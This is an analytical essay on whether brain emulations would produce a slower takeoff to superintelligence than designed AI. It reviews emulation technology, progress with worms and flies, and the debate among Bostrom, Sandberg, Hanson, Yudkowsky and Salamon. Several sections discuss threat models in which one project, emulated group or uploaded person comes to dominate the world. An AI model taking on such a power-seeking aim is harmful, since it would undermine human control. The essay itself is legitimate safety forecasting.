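# Would Brain Emulations Bring a Slower Takeoff than Designed AI?

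## Brain emulation, de novo AI and what "takeoff" means

A whole brain emulation is a running computer model of a particular brain, faithful enough to reproduce that individual's thought and behaviour. People often call making one "uploading". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Emulation matters to forecasts about machine intelligence because engineers could create a machine as capable as a person by copying a brain, without first working out how intelligence works. Developers of de novo AI instead design or train a system from scratch, without copying a particular brain. Today's language models are the main example.

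Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, which far exceeds human intelligence in nearly every field. Some writers expect a gentler takeoff if emulations come first. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, thought it "quite unlikely" that a takeoff from emulation would be anywhere near as fast as one from de novo AI. Whether that is right depends partly on what an emulation is and what "gentle" means.

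In 2026, de novo AI is far ahead of brain emulation. Companies already sell language models that write software, while the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes the emulation of a human brain as "likely a few decades away". The comparison therefore concerns either a route that was not taken or one that may still be taken, and people still disagree about which. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* addresses this question by considering when emulation could arrive relative to superintelligence.

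### What counts as an emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), usually called the Roadmap, is the standard technical account of brain emulation. It grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It distinguishes a simulation, which matches what a system does, from an emulation, which also matches how the system does it, at some chosen level of detail.

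The distinction between simulation and emulation can be stated formally. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, I its input and O(t) its output. The brain follows some rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X(t), update rule F and output rule G. If the model gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance, it simulates the brain. If F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states, it emulates the brain. Taken literally, this definition is too strict, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny errors grow until the model diverges from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that meets this standard may behave differently from the original, but only in ways the original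 might have behaved.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. The diary contains too little information to determine the structure of the writer's brain. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none, because it would include the structure that held the memory.

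Success also comes in degrees. In the Roadmap's scheme, a "species generic" emulation would show the full range of human behaviour and learning without being anyone in particular. An individual emulation would keep most of one person's memories and skills. A social criterion is whether the emulation can do all the tasks of some normally human job. This criterion probably matters most for questions about economic growth, and an emulation might meet it even if the person's friends and family found it a poor likeness.

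De novo AI is designed without copying a particular brain. The term "neural network", which is also used for language models, can mislead, but *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) calls modern AI architectures fundamentally different from brains. Training adjusts a network's numbers until its output fits the data, without using any brain's wiring. What Eth calls neuromorphic AI falls between brain emulation and de novo AI, because it borrows some principles from the brain without copying any one brain.

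### Scanning, translation and simulation

Making an emulation takes three technologies.

*Scanning* comes first. Bostrom, writing in The Conversation, says the likely method is to freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and pass the slices through an array of microscopes. This destroys the brain. The resolution has to be very fine because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less. Participants in the Oxford workshop mostly agreed on a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.

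*Translation* turns the images into a model. Software corrects the distortions from slicing, traces each cell from one slice to the next, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another) and identifies each cell's type. It then has to estimate how each part behaves, such as how strongly a synapse acts on the next cell. This last step is hard because electron microscopes show shape much better than chemistry, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem.

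*Simulation* runs the resulting model on a computer, which stores the state of every modelled part and repeatedly applies local rules to update it. The emulation also needs a simulated body and surroundings, or a robot, so that it has something to see and act on. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing virtual environment would take several hundred trillion operations a second, which is tiny compared with what simulating the brain requires.

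No step in this sequence requires anyone to explain intelligence. The Roadmap's central hypothesis is that a database of the brain's parts, plus the rules by which neighbouring parts affect each other, is enough to emulate it. Bostrom writes that the path needs "very sophisticated technologies, but no new deep theoretical breakthrough". Sandberg and Bostrom admit that one still needs some theory of the brain to know which data to collect and to test whether the model works. Even so, a team could in principle build a working human-level mind and have little idea why it works. We couldn't assume the same of developers who had designed a mind, though people who train large networks are in a fairly similar position.

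The three technologies have advanced at very different speeds. In scanning and translation, researchers have mapped about one cubic millimetre of human cortex at the level of synapses, less than a millionth of the brain, and have fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in that sample. Even the emulation of small animals remains incomplete. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

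Computing is much further along. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of a human brain, on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. This suggests that hardware is not the obstacle to a crude human-scale model. The network is a simulation rather than an emulation, because its individual connections were not copied from a brain. Magnetic resonance images determined how many neurons each small block of the model received and how likely neurons in one block were to connect to those in another, and a random number generator then drew the actual connections. The synapses therefore hold no one's memories, and because they never change, the network cannot learn. To save computer memory, the program regenerates each synapse from a random seed when a signal arrives instead of storing it.

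### How much detail, and how much computing

The Roadmap lists eleven levels of detail at which a model could follow the biology, from large functional modules at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. Brain emulation depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which is that at some level, a simple summary can replace the details below it without changing what the brain does. Computers have such a level, so one can emulate an old machine by reproducing its logic and ignoring the individual electrons. If brains don't have one, a faithful emulation is not achievable.

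In an informal poll, the workshop's participants mostly chose levels 4 to 6. The table gives the Roadmap's figures for emulating one human brain in real time.

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations a second | Memory (terabytes) | Earliest year for a $1 million machine with enough processing power, as projected in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Neurons as simple spiking units, with changing synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 to 2042 |
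| 5 | Also electrical state and ion flows in small compartments of each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 to 2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of metabolites and signalling chemicals | 10²⁵ | 1,000,000 | 2044 to 2087 |

The level 6 figure, for example, assumes that all the neurons are divided into 10¹⁶ compartments with 100 chemicals tracked in each, which gives 10¹⁸ quantities. If each update takes 1,000 operations and each quantity is updated 10,000 times a second, the total is 10²⁵ operations per second. Every factor is an order-of-magnitude guess. The earlier date in each row assumes that supercomputers keep improving at their pre-2008 pace, and the later date assumes that progress follows the slower trend of ordinary computers.

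The computing requirement grows ten-million-fold between levels 4 and 6, and ranges from 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ operations a second across levels 3 to 10. Later research has not settled which biological details are necessary, and Zanichelli and colleagues still count this question among the field's main open problems. Two workshop participants thought that the first emulations might need parts of levels 8 or 9, at 10²⁷ to 10³⁰ operations a second, with most of the work moving to the less detailed levels 4 or 5 once people understood the basics. A later version of the same mind could therefore need far less computing power than an early one.

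### Four questions inside "gentle"

Someone who predicts that emulations would bring a gentler takeoff may be answering any of four questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

An emulation of a competent accountant would, if it worked, begin about as good at accounting as that accountant. A de novo system's starting ability isn't tied to any person's. The first pocket calculators, for example, were better at arithmetic than nearly everyone from the day they went on sale.

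Takeoff speed is measured in calendar time. Suppose two projects each switch on an emulated accountant on 1 January. One takes thirty years to get from there to minds far beyond any human, and the other takes about three months. The second takeoff is much faster, even though both projects started at the same level.

A takeoff is continuous if capability rises without large jumps above its earlier trend. Continuity is different from slowness, though people often treat them as the same. If a system's output doubles every week, it grows about a million-fold in twenty weeks without breaking its trend. Growth can also be slow but discontinuous, as when a capability stays flat for a decade, jumps once, and then stays flat for another decade. A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gave nuclear weapons, which were far more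 powerful than any earlier bomb, as a historical example of a jump.

The remaining question is whether one project gets far ahead of the rest of the world, which would make the takeoff local. One company might produce the first working emulation and keep its scanning method secret for two years while its rivals have nothing, or ten companies might all succeed within a month of each other. The emulations could be identical in both cases. The value of a lead does depend on the takeoff's speed, since six months would matter little in a takeoff of thirty years but could be decisive in one that lasts only months.

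These questions are easy to confuse. Eth argues that the first emulation would be unlikely to take over the world, since billions of human-level minds already exist and none has done so. This seems sound as a point about starting level, but it leaves open how long the next step would take and what happens when one owner has a great many such minds. Eth does give separate reasons for expecting slow improvement.

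### Faster, more numerous or better

"Far beyond human" is ambiguous too. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms.

A speed superintelligence is a mind like a human one that runs much faster. At a thousand times human speed, a year's thinking takes a little under nine hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many human-level minds that together far outperform any existing group of people. A million emulated engineers might qualify if they could divide a problem well, but perhaps not if they were all copies of one engineer with the same blind spots. A quality superintelligence thinks better than any human, not merely faster or in greater numbers. It might find a proof that no mathematician would reach even with a thousand years and a thousand colleagues.

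For emulations, the first two forms look much closer than the third. More computing power can make emulations faster and more numerous without changing the scanned mind, but higher quality requires somebody to change the mind itself. A forecast that emulations would remain at human level for a long time could therefore be correct about quality but badly wrong about what a large group of fast emulations could do.

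How much of this could happen at once depends on the hardware overhang, meaning computing power already installed when the software first works, which would let many or very fast copies run immediately. As a rough example using the Roadmap's figures, suppose a machine is built to run one level 6 emulation in real time, with 10²⁵ operations a second and a million terabytes of memory, and level 4 turns out on the first day to be enough. The machine would have enough processing power for ten million level 4 emulations, but enough memory for only 125. The remaining processing power would have to go into speed, and in theory each of the 125 could run 80,000 times faster than a person thinks. Real machines would fall well short of that, because moving data between processors also takes time. Zanichelli and colleagues already name memory capacity and the links between processors, rather than processing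 power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains.

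## The argument for a slower takeoff, premise by premise

People who expect emulations to bring a slower takeoff mostly care about it because of safety. Sandberg (2011), in *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, a message to a mailing list, wrote that emulations "force a softer takeoff". He argued that the brain's architecture is messy and expensive to run, so raising an emulation's intelligence would be slow, though its owners could get more brainpower by running it faster or making more copies. He had no doubt that people would eventually upgrade emulations a long way, but he expected this to take a long time compared with how fast society adapts.

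Sandberg called the message a loose summary of two or three years of discussion at two institutes, and hoped much of it would appear more formally in Bostrom's forthcoming book. In the book, published three years later, Bostrom is far more doubtful about the claim than Sandberg was.

### Bostrom's two grounds

Bostrom (2014) discusses the claim in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, where he asks whether anyone should promote emulation research. The harder de novo AI looks to control, the more tempting emulation becomes as a safer route. He supposes for the sake of argument that the research succeeds, instead of accidentally producing neuromorphic AI, and considers three "putative advantages" of emulation: people would understand an emulation's abilities better, the emulation would inherit human motives, and the takeoff would be slower.

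He has reservations about all of them. We have long experience of what human minds can do, but none of how they respond to modifications meant to improve their performance. Human motives are only mildly reassuring, since people can be selfish and cruel, and nobody knows how a decent person would behave if given superhuman abilities and a chance at world domination. He writes that it "is not clear why" emulation should bring a slower takeoff, and offers two possible reasons, each introduced with "perhaps".

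One reason to expect a slower takeoff is that emulations may leave less hardware overhang. The brain evolved to run on cells, so copying its workings is probably an inefficient way to get intelligence from a computer. Suppose a company owns a machine that performs 10²⁴ operations a second. If an emulation needs 10²² operations a second, the Roadmap's estimate for level 5, the machine has the processing power for 100 of them. If a de novo system of equal ability needs only 10¹⁸, a figure invented for illustration, the same machine could run a million.

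This comparison assumes that both technologies arrive at the same time. If the emulation arrives twenty years later and computing power doubles every two years, the company's new machine is about a thousand times more powerful and can run 100,000 emulations. A delay of about 27 years would eliminate the difference in overhang. So emulations' inefficiency is a reason to expect less overhang only if emulation doesn't come much later than de novo AI would have.

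The other ground is that emulations may gain less from extra hardware. A de novo system might use all the available computing power for one giant integrated intellect. Emulations would surpass people "only in speed and size of population", in Bostrom's words, and would not achieve quality superintelligence. A brain has a fixed number of neurons, so extra hardware doesn't give an emulation a larger brain, whereas developers of a neural network can use it to train a larger network.

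Both grounds concern recalcitrance, Bostrom's word for how hard it is to raise a system's intelligence by one more step. In his model, the rate of improvement equals the quality-weighted effort put into improvement, divided by recalcitrance. A takeoff could therefore be fast despite high recalcitrance if the effort grew enough. Emulations could add to that effort because each one is also a potential researcher, and neither ground addresses this.

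Bostrom's doubt also fits his general view of takeoff. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, summarises his fourth chapter in *Superintelligence 6*. According to her summary, he thinks a fast or medium takeoff is likely but can't rule out a slow one. Grace was not persuaded by his argument for a relatively fast takeoff. Someone who shares her doubts about fast takeoffs has less reason to want emulations first, because they would expect de novo AI to take off more slowly too.

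### The argument as five premises

Neither Sandberg nor Bostrom sets the argument out in steps. One can rebuild it as follows.

1. The first emulation is about as able as the person whose brain it copies.
2. No cheap step leads from that emulation to a better kind of mind.
3. Hardware limits how fast emulations can run and how many of them there can be, so gains in speed and number come by degrees.
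4. De novo AI has no such starting point and may pass through the human range in a jump.
5. A slower passage gives people more time to respond.

Premises 1 to 3 describe a takeoff that begins at human level and rises smoothly. Premise 4 contrasts this with de novo AI, and premise 5 explains why the difference matters.

Premises 1 to 3 don't establish a slow takeoff, because continuous growth can still be fast. The argument also requires the assumption that the hardware available to emulations grows slowly in calendar time. Sandberg doesn't argue for this assumption in his message, and defending it probably requires economics more than neuroscience.

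The word "may" in premise 4 also limits the conclusion. Even if every premise is true, de novo AI might never have made the jump that emulation avoids.

### Where the first emulation starts

Premise 1 would be false if the first working emulation were much worse, or much better, than the original person. Of the two, worse is more likely. In The Conversation, Bostrom expects a cruder process to come before accurate emulation and to produce a "distorted human-ish mind". That mind would start below human level, or at human level in only some abilities. Improvement from there to a faithful copy might be gradual or might take a single repair.

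The choice of whom to scan also complicates the argument. In a 2008 online debate, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), the emulation researcher Carl Shulman imagined a leading nation that scans only a few people, chosen for high intelligence, relevant expertise and loyalty. Each emulation would be about as able as its original, as premise 1 requires, but the emulations would start at the top of the human range. The nation could also copy one outstanding chip designer a hundred times without any loss of ability, instead of finding and training a hundred such people as a country must today.

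### Whether a better mind is a cheap step away

The argument depends most on premise 2, because without it the human starting level would matter very little. The premise would be false if somebody could improve an emulated mind without first understanding it, or if that understanding came quickly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects de novo AI to improve itself very fast, at first thought about emulations much as Sandberg did. In response to the economist Robin Hanson, who had described an economy full of emulated workers, Yudkowsky wrote that emulations belong to the "modified-human family" and not to the AI family. He thought they would have the usual human failings, and that altering their brains would be difficult without superhuman intelligence. He initially saw them as "just people in silicon instead of carbon", and Hanson's scenario as "more of the same but faster" rather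 than an intelligence explosion.

Later in the same comment, Yudkowsky argued against this view. Hanson had predicted that engineers would soon cut the cost of running an emulation by several orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky replied that a technology able to make emulations a thousand times more efficient, without driving them insane, would be powerful enough to upgrade them too. If he is right, we can't assume both large efficiency gains and emulations that stay at human quality.

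Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably be far more detailed than it needed to be, and that he was measuring the gains from that starting point. Leaving out unnecessary detail is much easier than improving a mind. An engineer can stop tracking some chemical in every synapse, check whether the emulation still behaves like the same person, and start tracking it again if it doesn't. The engineer can do this without knowing how the person thinks, and doing it doesn't show how to make the person think better. Yudkowsky's inference seems strong if the gains come from rewriting how the brain computes, but weak if they come from leaving out detail.

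Anna Salamon, in a talk based on joint work with Shulman, accepts that the brain would be awkward to edit. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, she compares it to "spaghetti code", software so tangled that a change in one place breaks something elsewhere. But evolution improved brains without understanding them, by trying variations, and she points out that people could do the same with emulations by varying the simulated biology or the education. Most variations might fail, but once one works, its owners can copy it onto every machine they have, whereas training a person helps only that person.

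Some improvements don't require editing the emulation. Salamon suggests saving an emulation at a moment of peak productivity and restarting from that save whenever it tires. An emulated programmer could then begin every task in the state she was in on her most productive morning. She would be no cleverer than she was that morning, so this isn't a quality gain in the full sense, but a firm staffed this way would get more done than one would expect from the original person's record.

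Changes to an emulation might also make it more capable by making it less human. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), a workshop summary, reports a worry like this from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety. Tallinn wondered whether giving up part of an emulation's humanity might bring some other advantage, and whether emulations could thereby set off a takeoff that de novo AI would not. He didn't name a mechanism, but an owner who wants useful work has no particular reason to restore every trait that a crude scan lost.

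### Speed and numbers

Premise 3 would be false if a project could suddenly run many more emulations, or much faster ones, without waiting for the world to build more computers. Efficiency gains could make this possible. Hanson expected gains of several orders of magnitude to come early and easily. If they did, a software change might let a machine that had run one emulation run a thousand. He also expected further gains to become hard to find quite soon, so growth would slow after the initial burst.

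Buying existing hardware would have a similar effect. In the same debate, Shulman described a leading project buying much of the world's installed computing power, in several countries, to run its emulations. The project could grow a hundredfold this way even if the world's stock of computers didn't grow at all. Premise 3 is therefore more plausible for the world as a whole than for its richest project, and a local takeoff depends on that project's growth.

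Salamon lists four reasons why general AI could bring very fast change. Owners can copy it as quickly as they copy any software. They can move it to faster machines. Copies of one mind have fewer problems working together than strangers do. And an AI as good at AI research as its makers can work on improving itself. The first three reasons apply equally to an unmodified emulation, so a takeoff from emulation could be fast even if premise 2 is true.

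### The contrast with de novo AI

If de novo AI also passes through the human range gradually, premise 4 is false. A takeoff from emulation might still be slow, but it would not be slower than one from de novo AI, so speed would no longer be a reason to prefer emulation.

Bostrom gives one reason to expect a difference, although he presents it as a point about advance notice. Someone working on AI could make an unexpected conceptual breakthrough at any time, whereas emulation requires many laborious steps in scanning and modelling, which outsiders can watch. For this reason, he was confident in 2014 that emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away.

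However, advance notice is different from a slow takeoff. People can watch a dam being built for ten years and still have only a day between the closing of the gates and the flooding of their fields. In *Superintelligence 27*, Grace doubts that the transition to emulations would be slower than the transition to AI, partly because she sees an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation.

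### Emulation as an unstable state

Suppose premises 1 to 3 are true and the first emulation is an ordinary human mind that nobody can improve. Salamon argues that the takeoff still wouldn't stay gentle, because emulation "is not a stable state". If human researchers can design general AI, emulated researchers can design it sooner, since they can run faster and in greater numbers. A world with emulations therefore ends up with de novo AI, unless somebody permanently stops the research.

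Premise 1 therefore establishes only that emulations would start at human level. Emulated researchers exactly as able as their originals could build something better without changing their own minds, just as human engineers built calculators without improving anyone's arithmetic. The messiness of the brain, which Sandberg relied on, makes upgrading a brain slower but doesn't slow down designing a mind from scratch.

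Shulman raised much the same objection with Hanson in 2008, asking when "hand-coded AI" would arrive. Hanson replied that his scenario assumed emulation without other forms of machine intelligence, and that other scenarios needed their own analysis. That assumption is reasonable for studying an economy of emulations, but the scenario can't show that the world as a whole would have a gentle takeoff, because it excludes the most likely way for the gentle period to end.

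Salamon thinks passing through emulation would probably improve the odds of reaching a good stable state. She lists the stable states as totalitarianism, a controlled intelligence explosion, an uncontrolled one and human extinction. She favours emulation in part because a project with a lead in calendar time could give fast emulations much longer to work on safety. She is least certain whether anyone could make emulation come first, because better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI.

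Bostrom similarly describes what he calls a second transition. Mature AI would make emulation obsolete for everything except preserving individual minds, but emulation would not make AI obsolete. There may therefore be two waves of danger if emulation comes first, instead of one if AI does.

Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe if people develop de novo AI without emulations, *e* the risk from the transition to emulations, and *s* the risk from the later transition to AI in a world with emulations. The total risk with emulation first is *e* + (1 − *e*)*s*, which is lower than *a* only if *s* is less than (*a* − *e*)/(1 − *e*). With invented figures of 30% for *a* and 10% for *e*, emulations would have to reduce the risk from AI from 30% to below about 22% to lower the total risk.

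Bostrom thinks *s* would be lower than *a*. Emulations would be closer to the new AI in speed and number than biological people are, so the AI transition would be less explosive and the AI easier to control. He gives this argument little weight, because mature AI might still be far ahead of emulations. He finds it "very unclear" which order carries less total risk, and says developing emulation first should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about biological humanity's ability to manage the arrival of AI.

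### Whether slower is safer

Premise 5 is partly obvious. Bostrom says that a faster takeoff leaves less opportunity to adjust while it is happening. He adds two further problems when the speed comes from a hardware overhang. An AI that needs only a few processors is harder to contain by limiting its access to hardware. Small projects can also compete more easily with large ones, which increases the risk if large projects are more likely to be careful.

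But biological people have to respond in calendar time. Sandberg said only that upgrading would be slow by the standards of "at least the emulation society". An emulation society running at a thousand times human speed would live through fifty years in about eighteen days. Its members might find the change gradual and have plenty of time to pass laws about it, while a parliament of biological people might not have time to debate it. Premise 5 would then be false for biological people, even though the takeoff would be slow for the emulations.

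A slower takeoff also makes it more likely that several groups reach advanced machine intelligence at about the same time, because a lead of a few months matters less. Bostrom calls this a multipolar outcome and thinks it "very doubtful" that it would be desirable. The alternative is a singleton, his term for a single decision-maker at the top of the world order. It could prevent wars, technology races and the overuse of shared resources, which competing powers often fail to prevent even when all of them would benefit. He therefore allows that a faster takeoff might be worth its added risk if it avoided catastrophic coordination failures afterwards.

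Sandberg counts competition among many agents as an advantage. He argues that laws and markets can restrain emulations, because people have long experience of building societies out of unreliable humans, but that nobody could restrain a single super-AI. He admits that soft takeoffs have their own dangers, including conflict between groups, but thinks they leave more room for manoeuvre.

The disagreement depends on whether human institutions would still work for minds that people can copy and edit. Salamon warns that competition could erode human values if employers learned to separate job skills from everything that normally accompanies them. An emulated accountant who wants no friends or evenings off would be cheaper to employ than one who wants both. A competitive market could move towards this outcome without anyone choosing it. The experience of human societies that Sandberg cites is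 less helpful here, because no employer has ever been able to remove an employee's wish for company.

A slow takeoff may also not leave many powers in place. Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group could be enormous and still act as one. Sandberg had mentioned groups of this kind as a caveat, though he still regarded their rise as a human-derived soft takeoff. At the workshop Wiley describes, Randal Koene, the founder of the emulation charity Carboncopies, raised the simpler possibility that one uploaded person with bad intentions could come to dominate everyone else.

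Hanson found such scenarios far-fetched. He argued that firms would scan people chosen for sanity and earning power rather than fanatical loyalty. Copies of the same person could still fight, as even twins do, and knowledge of how to make emulations would leak to rivals before anyone's lead became decisive. Shulman replied that no American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave the technology with a private firm. A government could test copies for loyalty and regularly restore them from old saves, before they had time to change their minds. Hanson's forecast depends on commercial firms deciding whom to scan. If a government decides instead, even a slow takeoff could end with one group in control.

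## Animal brains and faulty human emulations as early steps

Premise 1 concerns the first emulation that works properly, but failures and partial successes would come before it. In the usual forecast, researchers emulate a worm, then a fly, a fish, a mouse and a monkey. The first human emulations are slow, damaged or confused, and only later ones match the people they copy. If the forecast is right, the public would have years of notice before any emulation could hold a job.

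Researchers are working in roughly this order. The Allen Institute describes efforts to replicate the brain functions of smaller animals on the way to a human brain. The table shows how far those efforts had come by late 2026. Most of the figures come from a survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, which leaves out monkeys.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|
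| Worm | 302 | All of it, in several individuals | Crawl towards an attractive chemical |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All of it | Predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | Reproduce single circuits, such as one that controls eye position |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | Run pieces of cortex with partly guessed wiring |
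| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Run a brain-sized network with randomly drawn connections |

Nobody has completed any step of the series, not even the worm.

### Why the worm's wiring was not enough

In 1986, after fifteen years of work, John White's team published the wiring diagram, or connectome, of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from nerve to muscle, and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. If a wiring diagram were enough to emulate the worm, somebody would probably have done it decades ago.

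One problem is that researchers can't yet work out how the worm's nervous system functions from its structure. The wiring diagram doesn't show, for example, whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. Only a few of the worm's neurons are thought to fire all-or-nothing spikes, so a modeller has to know how each cell's voltage changes with its inputs. That depends on the cell's ion channels, the pores that carry current through its membrane. Researchers have measured only a small share of these channels, so modellers often borrow the missing values from other species.

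Some signals also bypass the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi's team activated worm neurons with light while recording the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram didn't predict, because neurons release chemicals that act outside synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 signalling peptides, and no worm simulation includes them.

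OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals travel from the neurons to the body but not back, so what the body touches cannot affect the neurons. BAAIWorm, which another team introduced in 2024, also sends signals from the body back to the neurons. It models 136 neurons in great detail and connects them to a body with 96 muscles, which runs in real time at 30 frames a second. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does.

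BAAIWorm's developers also compared which neurons tended to be active together in the model and in recordings of real worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, so the correlation between two neurons was typically off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is a moderately good match, but the developers had adjusted the synapses to reproduce the recorded activity, so it gives little evidence about behaviour they hadn't fitted. The model also covers fewer than half of the worm's neurons.

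Simeon's team trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modeling the biology. The networks predicted neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. The rate at which errors fell as the team added data implies that predicting two minutes of a worm's roughly two-week life would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

### The fly, and the claim that somebody had uploaded one

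The fly's wiring has been more informative. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Philip Shiu and colleagues turned an early version of this map into a working model. Each model neuron adds up its inputs while its charge slowly leaks away, and it fires when the total passes a threshold. The team ignored the cells' shapes and inferred from each neuron's likely chemical messenger whether it excites or inhibits others.

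To test the model, the researchers switched on its sugar-sensing neurons and watched which others became active. The model correctly identified neurons that respond to taste and that a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons would trigger the feeding muscles, and they tested this prediction by activating those neurons with light in living flies. The same model identified the small circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae. These results are impressive for such simple simulated neurons, but they cover only the activity that follows one stimulus, which is much less than a fly's whole behaviour.

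In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup that Shiu had joined as head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to groom itself and eating. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company claimed that this was the first time an emulated fly brain had produced several behaviours in a simulated body, The Decoder reported in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

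Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains the method. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's model. It computes the brain's response over 15 milliseconds, then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Their activity sets the fly's speed and direction, or starts grooming or feeding. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, and the cycle repeats.

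But the brain model doesn't move the legs. A real fly has about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord that turn a command such as "walk forward" into coordinated steps, and Eon simulated none of them. It used an existing body model, NeuroMechFly, whose controllers were already trained to walk. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay published in response, points out that the video would have looked much the same if a short script had replaced the brain, telling the body to groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Carboncopies similarly objects that a body programmed to balance and walk can make almost any input look like behaviour.

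Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington demonstrated the problem in *The digital sphinx* (2026) by connecting a model of the worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body through an artificial neural network. They trained only that network, not the worm's wiring, by trial and error, rewarding it when the legs moved like a real fly's. The simulated fly walked, even though worms have no legs.

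The experiment has its own weaknesses. One peer reviewer noted that worms crawl rhythmically, so their wiring might have supplied a useful rhythm for walking. Another asked the team to repeat the test with shuffled or random connections, which they had not yet tried. The sphinx also does not reconstruct Eon's system, because Eon had published no code to copy and says it chose some of the connections between brain and body by hand. The sphinx still shows that lifelike walking is very weak evidence that a brain model is faithful.

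Shiu largely accepted the criticism. He told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. In its own account, Eon also described the visual activity in the video as somewhat "decorative" and acknowledged that learning, hunger and hormones were largely missing.

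Better data have since filled one of the gaps. In September 2026, researchers from Janelia, Cambridge and Google published a connectome of 166,700 neurons from a male fly, including the nerve cord and its links to the brain. Correcting the computer's tracing errors took 44 person-years, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), a Chinese news report. Two days after publication, a graduate student had used the map to steer a fly around Minecraft. Other programmers used it to play Doom and Super Mario 64, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

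The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". He found that most of those whose code he could locate didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The programmer who made a fly play the rhythm game Beat Saber had overtrained the system on a single song, and it made little use of what the fly saw.

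### Fish and mice

A zebrafish larva has fewer neurons than an adult fly, but it is transparent, so researchers can watch activity in about 80% of its brain at once. That is far more than in a fly or a mouse, although their methods are usually too slow to catch individual spikes. Several teams have imaged whole larval brains finely enough to see synapses, but they haven't finished tracing the neurons. Existing models cover single abilities, such as controlling the position of the eyes or swimming along with a moving scene. A fish emulation would combine a complete wiring map with recordings of nearly the whole brain, which nobody can yet do for any animal.

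The mouse is the first mammal in the series. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That is slightly fewer neurons than in the fly's brain but about ten times as many synapses, so each mouse neuron has many more connections to trace. Software found the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, which is only 2 to 3% of the brain.

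Large simulations of mouse cortex use statistical rules to set most of their connections, much as CerebroSim did at human scale. They can help researchers test theories about cortical activity, but they don't copy any particular mouse's brain.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a whole mouse brain in real time with simple neurons would take about 10¹⁴ operations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single modern graphics processor is fast enough but holds at most 288 gigabytes, so the model would need four to seven processors to fit in memory, with very fast links between them.

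### Copying one animal's memories

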